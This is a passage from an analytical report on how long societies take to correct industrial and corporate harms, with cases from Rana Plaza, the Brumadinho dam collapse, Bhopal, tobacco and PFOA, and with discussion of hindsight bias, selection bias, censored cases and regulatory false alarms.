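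### Tazreen and Rana Plaza

On 24 November 2012 a fire at Tazreen Fashions, a clothing factory near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killed at least 112 people. Managers had told workers to ignore the alarm, and the building had no outside fire escape. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building containing five clothing factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Cracks had appeared the day before. A bank in the building sent its staff home, but the factories ordered their workers back in.

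Within three weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, H&M, Inditex (the owner of Zara) and dozens of other companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The earlier fire at the Tazreen factory had not led to a similar agreement.

The lack of a proposal can't explain this, because labour groups had drafted a binding safety agreement before either disaster. The American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo signed it in 2012, but it needed four companies to take effect, and no others joined after Tazreen. The Accord drew heavily on that draft.

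Scale alone does not seem to explain the difference, although Rana Plaza killed ten times as many people. A fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, had killed more than 250 people in September 2012, and Pakistan did not get a similar accord until a decade later. That factory's main customer was one German discount chain, while Rana Plaza had supplied many well-known brands, whose labels reporters found in the rubble.

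After Tazreen, Walmart said that a supplier had used the factory without its permission. That excuse was less convincing after a second disaster in five months. The search for bodies also kept Rana Plaza in the news for almost three weeks, and the army ended the search on the day H&M and Inditex announced that they would sign the Bangladesh factory safety accord. The victims had no more political power than those at Tazreen, so the difference seems to be that the brands were more afraid of losing customers.

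Auditors had visited some of the Rana Plaza factories for foreign buyers, but they had not checked whether the building was structurally sound. Under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, independent engineers inspected factory buildings, and their reports were published. Brands had to make sure suppliers could afford the repairs, and they had to stop buying from suppliers that refused to make them. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and two cases ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million.

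By October 2014 the engineers had inspected about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. Factories had fixed about 85% of the original hazards by 2018, although many had missed their deadlines. The repairs removed many of the conditions that had killed people at Tazreen and Rana Plaza, though nobody can count the collapses they prevented.

### Mariana and Brumadinho

Mines store their waste, a wet sludge called tailings, behind dams. They build an upstream dam in stages, resting each new wall partly on the tailings already behind it. This is cheap, but waterlogged tailings can suddenly behave like a liquid and carry the wall away.

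On 5 November 2015, an upstream tailings dam failed near Mariana, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The failure killed 19 people and polluted the river Doce as far as the Atlantic. The dam's owner, Samarco, was a joint venture of the mining companies Vale and BHP. Six months after the failure, Minas Gerais stopped licensing new upstream dams but allowed existing ones to remain. In 2017, the federal mining regulator began requiring owners to submit stability declarations twice a year.

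Vale owned an old upstream dam near Brumadinho, in the same state, with a canteen and offices directly below it. In May 2018 an engineer at TÜV SÜD, the German firm that Vale paid to assess the dam, told colleagues it would probably fail the test for liquefaction and that, strictly speaking, they could not certify it. The test calculates a factor of safety:

```
factor of safety = strength of the material / stress on it
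```

A dam with a factor of safety below 1 is expected to fail. Experts advising Vale had recommended a factor of at least 1.3. TÜV SÜD calculated 1.09 for Vale's dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, but certified it as stable in June and September 2018. In October, an internal Vale report put the yearly chance of collapse at twice the maximum the company considered tolerable. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people, most of them Vale employees and contractors. Vale said it had seen no sign of imminent danger, and TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility.

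If Vale's report marks first internal knowledge, the concealment lag was under four months. When a harm is sudden, a few months are enough.

Three weeks after the second disaster, at Brumadinho, the regulator banned upstream dams and told owners to dismantle the existing ones. In 2016, campaigners in Minas Gerais had proposed a stricter state law called "Sea of Mud Never Again". State legislators let it stall until Brumadinho, then passed it within a month.

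| Disaster | Main binding response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | US right-to-know law | 22 months |
| Tazreen, 2012 | None before Rana Plaza | |
| Rana Plaza, 2013 | Safety accord | 3 weeks |
| Mariana, 2015 | No new upstream dams in the state | 6 months |
| Brumadinho, 2019 | Ban on all upstream dams | 3 weeks |

In all three countries, the strongest measure followed a second event. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that a single disaster seldom creates an opportunity for new policy, though repeated experience often does. Three cases chosen for their contrasts can't establish a rule, but they suggest that excuses for a disaster are harder to believe when there has been an earlier one.

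### Quick but narrow

Disasters shorten the response lag because they remove most of the obstacles that make other harms slow to prove. The injuries occur within minutes of the cause, and the victims are in one place and know what happened to them. When a building collapses, no one has to calculate a relative risk to establish that the collapse killed the people inside. The vinyl chloride cancer cluster at Louisville had a similar effect on the lag for similar reasons, though the cancers had taken decades to develop.

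The same features make the correction narrow, because a disaster gives vivid evidence about one hazard and very little about nearby hazards. The clearest example is Bhopal, where the factory had already been leaking waste into the ground when the gas escaped, as *Learning from the past to plan for the future* points out. The contamination involved the same company, the same place and many of the same residents, but no single event made everyone notice it.

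Safety fixes made after one disaster left other hazards in place. After Bhopal, Union Carbide spent about $5 million on safety at the sister plant in West Virginia, mostly on the methyl isocyanate (MIC) unit. In 1985 the plant leaked a different chemical, for which its new gas-tracking software had no data. In Bangladesh, engineers for the Accord, a factory safety agreement, checked wiring, fire exits and structures but not boilers. The Accord added boilers after a 2017 boiler explosion killed 13 people at a factory its engineers had inspected. It never covered food factories, and in 2021 a fire at a juice factory near Dhaka killed more than 50 people, many of them behind a locked exit.

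The Toxics Release Inventory is an exception because it covers routine pollution, which had little to do with the sudden leak in Bhopal, India, that prompted it. Campaigners had wanted that information for years and used the disaster to get it. A disaster can therefore lead to the correction of other harms if somebody has already drafted the correction.

### How attention fades

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how public concern usually rises and fades. After the "alarmed discovery" of a problem, people realise what solving it would cost, and their interest declines. Birkland generally looks for a disaster's effects within two years. Industry groups know that the pressure is temporary, so they can gain a great deal just by delaying reform.

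Rules requiring chemical disclosure came 22 months after Bhopal, but the US workplace regulator did not issue its rule on preventing such accidents until 1992, after a 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Texas had killed 23 workers. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned anything, since many such laws only increase funding for existing programmes.

Attention can also fade after a rule takes effect. Most owners of upstream dams in Minas Gerais missed the February 2022 deadline for dismantling them and negotiated extensions. In 2020 the Accord's work in Bangladesh passed to a council where factory owners hold a third of the seats. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency let more factories file shortened reports to the inventory, but Congress reversed the change in 2009. The inventory was easier to defend because it produced new local figures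 every year, which gave its supporters new reasons to care.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused a disaster but, often by luck, did not. Suppose that a plant has a faulty valve and that one leak in twenty happens when the wind is blowing towards houses. If *p* is the chance that any leak is harmful:

```
average number of near misses before the first disaster = (1 - p) / p
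```

If the probability *p* that a leak kills people is 1/20, the plant would have an average of 19 harmless leaks before the first fatal one. Each harmless leak would be as good evidence about the valve as the fatal one.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they noticed the valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it did not. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the reactor had been running at nearly full power. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

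People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley gave volunteers accounts of a spacecraft manager who had skipped some checks. The volunteers rated him almost as highly when the mission succeeded only by luck as when nothing had gone wrong, and much lower when it failed. Ayres and Rohatgi suspected that people in industry make a similar mistake, unconsciously taking the absence of a massive failure as evidence that a system is fail-safe. Small leaks were common at Bhopal, and when a worker reported one an hour before the disaster, his supervisor decided to deal with it after the tea break.

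Companies also have more calculating reasons to ignore a near miss. A written report costs money to follow up and may later reach a plaintiff's lawyer through discovery. Regulators often never hear of a near miss, and those who do may lack the staff to respond. Bhopal's state, Madhya Pradesh, had 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories, and they considered the Union Carbide plant a model of safety.

It is reasonable to treat a near miss as somewhat less serious if a backup system stopped the accident, because the event also shows that the backup worked. The nuclear industry made this argument about Three Mile Island. The argument fails when only the wind direction or a low power level prevented the harm.

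American aviation found a way to collect this evidence. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the near miss. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

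### Acting before the disaster

Ayres and Rohatgi wrote that study after study had found new safety regulations "adopted largely after major accidents". "Largely" is fair. Societies also correct some hazards before any catastrophe, although people often claim that they never do.

Some companies had taken precautions with methyl isocyanate (MIC) before Bhopal, using the same chemical knowledge that was available to Union Carbide. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese chemical firms refused to store MIC in big tanks. Bayer's German plants could divert a massive leak into an area that workers could flood with water.

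In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments that combined genes from different species. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. No one had been hurt. Biologists later decided that most of the experiments were safer than they had feared, so the precautions may not have prevented a catastrophe, but they show that people can act without waiting for one. It helped that only a few laboratories could do the work and that they lost little by pausing.

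It is easier for regulators to act early when a company needs their permission to sell. In September 1960 an American firm applied to market thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The firm could start selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer assigned to the case, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete. By the time German doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects in November 1961, it had injured thousands of children abroad, but it had never gone on general sale in the United States. A 1938 law let Kelsey hold the drug back. Congress had passed it after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people.

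## The lags compared, and which channel forced each correction

The correction lags range from under four months for the dam at Brumadinho to more than half a century for asbestos, tobacco and PFOA. Each row of the table covers one harm or one denial, because an industry often learned of several harms at different times. Lags are in years unless marked otherwise, and brackets give a second defensible date. The remedy dates for asbestos, vinyl chloride, leaded petrol and PFOA are for the United States.

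| Harm | First internal knowledge | Public evidence | Effective remedy | Concealment lag | Response lag | Trigger | Channel that did the forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial that smoking causes lung cancer | 1953 | 1950 | 2006 | −3 | 56 | Release of company papers, 1994–98 | Discovery, then a government lawsuit |
| Denial that nicotine is addictive | 1961 | 1988 at the latest | 2006 | Up to 27 | 18 or more | Same | Same |
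| Asbestosis | 1935 | 1898 | 1989 (2024) | −37 | 91 (126) | *Borel* ruling, 1973 | Liability and regulators |
| Cancer from asbestos | 1943 | 1943–49 | 1989 (2024) | 0–6 | 40–46 (75–81) | Same | Same |
| Liver damage from vinyl chloride | 1959 | 1949 | 1975 | −10 | 26 | Louisville cancers, 1974 | Regulators |
| Liver cancer from vinyl chloride | Nov 1972 | Apr 1973 to Jan 1974 | Apr 1975 | 5–14 months | 15–24 months | Same | Regulators |
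| Leaded petrol | Not known | 1924 (1965) | 1986 | Not known | 62 (21) | Catalytic converters, 1975 | Regulators |
| CFCs, industrial countries | None found | 1974 | 1996 (1987) | None found | 22 (13) | Ozone hole, 1985 | Scientists, then regulators |
| Liver damage from PFOA | 1961 | Early 1980s | 2015 (2020) | About 20 | About 35 (40) | Farmer's lawsuit, 1998 | Discovery, then regulators |
| Enron's accounts | June 1999 | May 2001 | Dec 2001 | 23 months | 7 months | Reports on partnerships, Oct 2001 | Short sellers, then journalists |
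| Wirecard's accounts | 2015 (2018) | 2015 | 2020 | 0 (−3) | 5 | Special audit, 2020 | Employee, journalists, then auditors |
| Gas leaks at Bhopal | May 1982 | Sept 1982 | Dec 1984 | 4 months | 27 months | The 1984 leak | Disaster |
| Unsafe garment factories, Bangladesh | Not known | 2012 or earlier | About 2018 | Not known | 6 or more | Rana Plaza, 2013 | Disaster |
| Brumadinho dam | Oct 2018 | Jan 2019 | Jan 2019 | Under 4 months | None | The collapse | Disaster |
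| Smoking itself | 1953 | 1950 | **None yet** | −3 | 76 so far | | |
| PFAS still in use | Varies | Varies | **None yet** | Varies | Still running | | |
| Polluted ground at Bhopal | Not known | Not known | **None yet** | Not known | Still running | | |

To keep all its dates about the same harm, the PFOA row starts in 1961, when DuPont's toxicologist found enlarged livers in rats. That starting date is a little early, because he was testing related Teflon chemicals. The 45-year correction lag given earlier starts from the company's 1970 memo.

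### Response usually took longer than concealment

Eleven of the corrected harms have dates for both lags, and in eight of them the response lag was longer. The exceptions are Enron, Brumadinho and possibly nicotine. The eleven cases are not all independent, since tobacco, asbestos and vinyl chloride each supply two.

The result also depends on what counts as public evidence. By the European Environment Agency's stricter dating, scientists had identified asbestosis by 1929 at the latest, lung cancer from asbestos in 1955, and lung cancer from smoking in 1951. With those dates, the response lags would still be 60, 34 and 55 years, all much longer than the concealment lags. For PFOA, however, if public evidence means proof of disease in people, it dates from 2011, which makes the concealment lag 50 years and the response lag four.

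Secrecy may have done serious harm even where the concealment lag was short, because that lag ends when outsiders first have some evidence, and companies can keep hiding better evidence long afterwards. The asbestos manufacturers kept the tumour experiments unpublished after doctors had begun to publish on cancer, and the tobacco companies fought for decades over the release of their files. Concealment therefore caused some of the response lag, though nobody can say how much.

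### Few channels worked alone

Only disasters ended a harm without help from another channel, and at Bhopal and Brumadinho they did so by shutting down the operation. In Bangladesh, a disaster led brands to sign the safety accord within three weeks, but the factories took about five years to make most of the repairs.

The other corrections needed several channels, often in much the same order. Documents reached scientists, scientists gave regulators and juries evidence to act on, and insurers and investors reacted once they expected to pay. PFOA is the fullest example. Documents from one farmer's lawsuit led to a federal complaint and to a class action, whose settlement paid for the research that later supported thousands of injury claims. Other scientists followed, and Gaber and colleagues counted more than 2,500 publications on PFOA and related chemicals between 2002 and 2020, over four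 times as many as in all the years before. Better instruments must account for some of that increase.

Tobacco research changed in a similar way. The first study based on the industry's internal documents appeared in 1995, and *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes it as the start of a new approach to tobacco control. Later studies of the documents showed, for example, that the companies ran youth smoking prevention programmes to fight regulation.

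Insurers and investors seldom acted first when the harm fell on other people. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy nine years after *Borel*, and Johnson & Johnson's shares fell after a jury had awarded billions over its talc. Insurers refused to cover asbestos workers as early as 1918, but this protected the insurers and left the workers breathing the dust. Investors acted much earlier against Enron because the money at risk was their own.

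Employees often started a correction but never completed one alone. The plant physician at Louisville needed a regulator, and Pav Gill at Wirecard needed a newspaper. Vincent Kaminski's objections at Enron stayed inside the company and did not force a correction.

### A test for "forced"

A reasonable test of whether a channel forced a correction is to estimate when the remedy would have come about without that channel, with everything else unchanged. The difference between that date and the actual one is how much the channel sped up the remedy. If there is hardly any difference, the channel did not force the correction, however prominent it is in the story.

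The test is known to mislead when two channels were each strong enough to force the correction alone. Removing either one then changes nothing, so neither seems to have mattered, and the two have to be removed together. The estimate is also a guess unless it can be compared with a real case, such as a country where the channel was missing.

**Leaded petrol.** UN DESA, the United Nations' economic and social department, concluded in a 2015 report that the key motive for removing lead was that it interfered with catalytic converters. Suppose the EPA had required unleaded petrol for cars with converters but had never limited lead for the sake of health. Leaded petrol's share of sales fell from nearly all to 40% in the ten years to 1985, or about six points a year. At that pace the last of it would have gone in:

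```
1985 + 40 / 6 ≈ 1992
```

The health limits therefore brought the remedy forward by about six years. The true figure is probably larger because some people keep old cars for a very long time.

Without the converters, the health rule would have aimed to cut lead emissions by only 60–65%, and carmakers would not have opposed the oil and lead industries. New Zealand, which had the health evidence but no converter requirement for new cars, kept leaded petrol until 1996. Both channels pass the test, and the converters probably made the larger difference. UN DESA is right about the main motive, but on this estimate health regulation spared Americans several years of exposure.

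**PFOA.** Without the documents from the farmer's lawsuit, the EPA would have had no case against DuPont in 2004, and the manufacturers might not have agreed in 2006 to give up PFOA. But the EPA was already paying attention to these chemicals and would probably have acted on PFOA eventually. 3M had reported PFOS to the agency in 1998, and PFOS production ended in 2002 without a similar lawsuit. Discovery seems to pass the test, though nobody can say how many years it saved.

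The panel of epidemiologists that the settlement created did not force the phase-out, because it reported its first links to disease in 2011, five years after the manufacturers had agreed to stop. Its findings did force compensation, because DuPont had promised not to dispute them.

### Lags in other collections

The cases in the table are famous, some because they took so long to correct, so it is useful to check them against studies that include every case meeting a stated condition. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 medicines that at least one country withdrew between 1957 and 2011 because of deaths. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels convicted of fixing prices or dividing markets. *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young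 children* (Bourguignon, Parent and colleagues, 2018) timed the European Union's phase-out of 52 substances it had listed as "of very high concern".

Two other collections use hand-picked examples, so they are closer to the famous cases. UN DESA compared nine environmental and health problems. In *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026) reviewed four well-documented cases of chemicals poisoning wildlife.

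| Collection | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN DESA: ozone | First scientific warning | Global agreement | 13 years |
| UN DESA: PCBs, DDT and mercury | First scientific warning | Global agreement | 55–58 years |
| Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci: four wildlife poisonings | First signs of harm in animals | Restriction of the chemical | Several years to several decades; one chemical not banned |
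| Bourguignon and colleagues: 52 substances | Official listing as a serious hazard | Phase-out date | About 7 years on average |
| Onakpoya and colleagues: 81 medicines launched after 1950 | First reported death | First withdrawal in any country | More than 2 years for 47% |
| Levenstein and Suslow: 81 cartels | First known agreement | Members stop colluding | 8.1 years on average; median 7 |

These lags are measured differently, so ranking them would be a mistake. The lag for a medicine ends when the first country acts, but the UN's lags end only when there is a global agreement. Sweden banned open uses of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, in 1972, and agricultural use of the insecticide DDT in 1970. Ending the lags at those bans would cut the one for PCBs from 58 years to 35, and the one for DDT from 55 to 21. The UN figures also use different dates for an agreement. The DDT lag ends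 when a treaty came into force in 2004, three years after countries adopted it, while the ozone and mercury lags end at signature.

The lags for medicines would look much longer if they were measured until every country had withdrawn the drug. Only 26 of the 95 had reportedly been withdrawn in every country that sold them. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995, then withdrew it again in 1999.

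The PCB case also resembles the older cases in the table. In 1937 a researcher named Drinker presented evidence of harm at a meeting attended by Monsanto, General Electric and the US Public Health Service, and then published it. Secrecy therefore can't explain why Sweden's ban, the first on the UN's timeline, came 35 years later.

In the wildlife cases, the delays came at different stages. Vultures in South Asia began dying in the 1990s, and scientists needed years to discover that the cause was diclofenac, a painkiller in the dead cattle the birds ate. By early 2002 the vultures' numbers had fallen by more than 95%. India banned veterinary use of the drug in 2006, fairly soon after scientists had made the connection. With tributyltin, an ingredient of paint for ships' hulls, most of the delay came after the harm had been reported. France restricted it in 1982, more than a decade after the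 first reports of harm to shellfish, mainly to protect its oyster industry. A worldwide ban took until 2003–2008. Neither the United States nor the European Union has yet banned a chemical that protects tyres but turns into a poison that kills coho salmon.

Bourguignon and colleagues measure the delay only after the authorities have accepted that a substance is dangerous, so their seven years include almost no time spent establishing the danger. The average delay also grew, from 6.5 years for substances listed in 2008–2010 to 7.7 years for those listed in 2011–2013. Another 42 substances, listed between December 2013 and July 2017, had no phase-out decision by September 2017. The authorities dealt with about ten substances a year. At that rate, they would need about 141 years to work through the 1,409 chemicals that researchers had by then named as possible hormone disruptors, though many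 of these may turn out to be harmless.

Medicines provide the best evidence that finding a harm sooner does not by itself correct it sooner. Deaths were first reported sooner after launch for newer drugs, but the time from the first reported death to withdrawal did not consistently shorten over six decades. Reports of individual cases were used as evidence in 83% of withdrawals, so regulators were not usually waiting for conclusive proof. Some of the delay was defensible. Drugs that killed people at normal doses took an average of four years to withdraw, while drugs that killed through overdose took 13, perhaps because the latter were safe enough when taken properly.

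Cartels fit this report's definition of correction lag most closely, because their members know what they are doing from the day they agree to do it. The start date is the earliest agreement that investigators can document, so the true lag may be longer. Eight years is not unusual for a cartel. Harrington and Wei report in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that most studies put the average duration at five to seven years. They estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing or being caught, which implies an average life of about six years (1/0.17).

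Almost 80% of the 81 cartels ended with action by the competition authorities, but the authorities may not have forced all of those endings. The first member to confess can escape punishment, and companies tend to confess when a cartel is no longer profitable. When Rhône-Poulenc, a French chemical company, was in trouble over fixing vitamin prices, it also confessed to a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive. Monsanto had refused to join that cartel and was expanding, so the agreement no longer had much effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its methylglucamine cartel, whose two members controlled the entire world market for that chemical.

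## Hindsight and selection bias in the record

Most of the harms compared above are famous, many of the documents used to date them came from lawsuits, and everyone who has studied them knew how they ended. Some of these facts make correction look slower than it usually is, others make it look faster, and nobody can calculate how far these effects cancel out.

### Reading a memo after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the best-known early experiments. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about how the event ended. Four other groups read an extra sentence that presented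 one of the outcomes as true. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four got false information.

English-speaking students who did not know how the war ended put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind across the experiments, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

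Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Students told to answer as if they did not know the outcome still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who did not know. When others had to guess what uninformed students had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. A historian who asks what a research director believed in 1953 faces much the same task.

Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts they thought were important. One sentence in the passage described British officers learning caution after early defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 among those who knew no outcome and 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

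Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 success with 890 participants and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Hundreds of papers have studied hindsight bias in other ways, so there is little doubt that it exists. But the 10.8 points do not show how much it distorts the reading of a company memo.

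A search through a large archive makes the problem worse. Suppose a company's scientists write 50 memos about a substance. If the substance is harmless, 5% of the memos express alarm anyway, and if it is harmful, 40% do. An alarming memo drawn at random is good evidence, because it is eight times as likely if the substance is harmful. But a lawyer reads all 50 and quotes the worst. If each memo is independent of the others, the chance that a harmless substance's file contains at least one alarming memo is:

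```
1 - 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92
```

A harmful substance's file almost certainly contains one too, so the quotation is only about 1.08 times more likely to exist if the substance is harmful than if it is harmless. That makes it very weak evidence of harm unless the reader also learns what the other 49 memos contained.

This objection is fairly weak against the tobacco record. The British scientists' 1958 report covered everyone they had met in the industry, not just the people who were alarmed, and the companies did not use their own archive to show that Minnesota's selection of documents was unfair.

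The 1982 inspection report on the Bhopal plant is weaker evidence of what Union Carbide knew than it seems in hindsight. Many inspections of chemical plants must find leaking valves, but hardly anyone quotes the reports on plants that never had a disaster.

Hindsight therefore tends to make a company's first internal knowledge appear earlier than it was, which makes both the concealment lag and the correction lag appear longer. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias, found that more biased authors wrote more distorted articles, and that reading such an article could increase a reader's own bias. Much of the history of the tobacco documents comes from lawyers who had sued the companies.

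The best way to correct for these biases is to have people date the documents without knowing what happened next. They should work from a random sample of each file, including the reassuring memos, and some files should concern substances that turned out to be harmless. The sampling, at least, is practical, since the special master in Minnesota drew random samples from a huge archive to rule on privilege.

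### Only the slow cases become famous

Selection by fame distorts the average even if every date is right. Suppose that correction times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 years, which means that a harm is equally likely to end in any year, however long it has already lasted. Suppose also that only harms lasting at least 15 years become famous. The share that does so is:

```
e^(-15/10) ≈ 0.22
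```

A harm that has lasted 15 years still has 10 more to run on average, because its age makes no difference. The famous cases therefore average:

```
15 + 10 = 25 years
```

A historian who knew only the famous cases would estimate the average duration of a harm at two and a half times its true value. Half of all the harms would have ended within seven years.

A milder rule still causes a large error. If a harm's chance of becoming famous rises in proportion to how long it lasts, the famous cases average 20 years. The real rule is unknown and depends on more than duration. Bhopal became famous because thousands of people died in one night, although its response lag was only 27 months.

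The European Environment Agency chose the cases for the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) on the advice of its editors, an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini. The founders of the collegium, an academy, included Irving Selikoff and Cesare Maltoni, who had helped expose the dangers of asbestos and vinyl chloride. The agency acknowledges that most cases in both volumes are "false negatives", in which early warnings existed but nobody acted on them. PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, counts only five stories showing the benefits of responding quickly.

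Selecting cases because they were failures determines some of the findings in advance, though it is a sensible way to learn from failure. In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, Le Menestrel and Rode found that in virtually every case they reviewed, warnings were available and companies could profit by carrying on. A collection of ignored warnings was bound to include available warnings, and it can't show how often companies with the same incentive stopped in time. Le Menestrel and Rode also caution that blaming business with hindsight often misses managers' contradictory motives.

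The repair is to include every case that meets a rule set beforehand, as the studies of drug withdrawals and cartels did.

### Only some files are open

Historians can usually date when a company first knew of a harm only if a court or an official investigation has opened its files. That is one reason the date is unknown for leaded petrol and for Bangladesh's garment factories. Nobody has found records showing that CFC makers hid evidence of ozone loss, but no known lawsuit has forced them to open their archives, as Minnesota's lawsuit forced the tobacco companies to do.

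Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings look for serious injuries and a defendant that can pay. They also prefer cases with evidence that the defendant knew, because it can bring punitive damages. Litigation therefore probably over-represents concealment, which makes the average concealment lag look too long. Sealed and destroyed documents can make the lag look too short, because the earliest memo may be among them.

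Correcting this selection bias would require access to the files of companies chosen without regard to whether anyone had sued them. Companies are unlikely to grant that access voluntarily, since the vinyl chloride companies withheld their most important animal results even when NIOSH ordered them to share what they knew.

### Harms that have not ended

An average response lag calculated only from corrected harms leaves out the harms still running, which makes correction look faster than it is. Smoking has continued since the 1950 studies, so its response lag is at least 76 years, but nobody knows how long it will end up being. Statisticians call such a case censored.

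Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, deals with this. Suppose that three harms ended after 5, 10 and 20 years, and that two others are still running after 15 and 30 years. The three corrected harms lasted about 12 years on average, with a median of 10. Survival analysis also uses the other two, for as long as anyone has observed them:

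| Years since start | Harms still under observation | Corrected at that point | Share still running afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The harm observed for only 15 years leaves the count before year 20 without counting as corrected. The share still running first falls below half at 20 years, so the median lag is 20 years, twice the median of the corrected cases. If the yearly chance of correction is constant, the mean is the total years observed divided by the number of corrections:

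```
(5 + 10 + 20 + 15 + 30) / 3 ≈ 27 years
```

The method assumes that the harms still running are otherwise like the rest. That is doubtful for cigarettes, which have millions of addicted customers.

Recent corrections also look quick because the record leaves out recent harms that haven't yet been corrected. A harm that began in 2016 and had ended by 2026 can't have lasted more than ten years, and harms from the same year that are still going on aren't counted. This may explain part of the finding that deaths from newer medicines came to light sooner after launch.

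Survival analysis cannot correct for harms that nobody has found, because they are not in the data. The collapse of Arthur Andersen let researchers estimate that only about a third of accounting frauds normally come to light. No similar event has exposed the hidden harms of products.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Almost every case so far involves a warning that proved right, but the people who received those warnings could not know at the time that they would. Judging whether they were unreasonably slow requires knowing how many similar warnings proved wrong.

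Hansen and Tickner wrote *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency that builds on a journal article, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as needless regulation. A case counted as a false positive only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on journal articles.

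| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign, the Food and Drug Administration's long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not stop precautions from being taken.

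Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original article had labelled many uncertain risks as real. He said it had, for example, treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. He argued that even a non-existent risk can pass as real under such criteria, which might explain why the article found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they list all 88 so that others can classify them for themselves.

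The 32 unsettled cases matter more than how any single case was classified. It is hard to prove that something is harmless, so a mistaken regulation can stay in that group indefinitely. If all 32 involved regulating something harmless, the false positives would be 36 of the 88 cases, or 41%. But some will prove to be real harms. One of the 32 is the claim that Teflon causes health problems, and by 2012 the C8 Science Panel had linked PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, to two cancers.

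The 88 cases also came from critics' writings rather than from a list of all precautionary rules, so four out of 88 is not an error rate. Someone deciding whether to believe a warning should also count the false alarms that no government acted on, such as the warning about the MMR vaccine. It led to no regulation, but some British parents stopped vaccinating their children.

Hansen and Tickner also suggest that the count is low because agencies usually demand so much evidence before acting that they make few mistakes of this kind. If so, the count is a poor guide to what would happen if agencies acted on less evidence. The review is good evidence against the claim that the record is full of proven false alarms, but much weaker evidence for acting on every early warning.

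### What a weak warning costs

The 1976 swine flu campaign shows the harm and expense that can result from acting on a weak warning. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the campaign in December. They had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came, and the campaign cost roughly $224 million, including lawsuits.

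A simple way to judge such a decision is to work out how likely the danger had to be:

```
minimum probability = cost of acting / loss that acting would prevent
```

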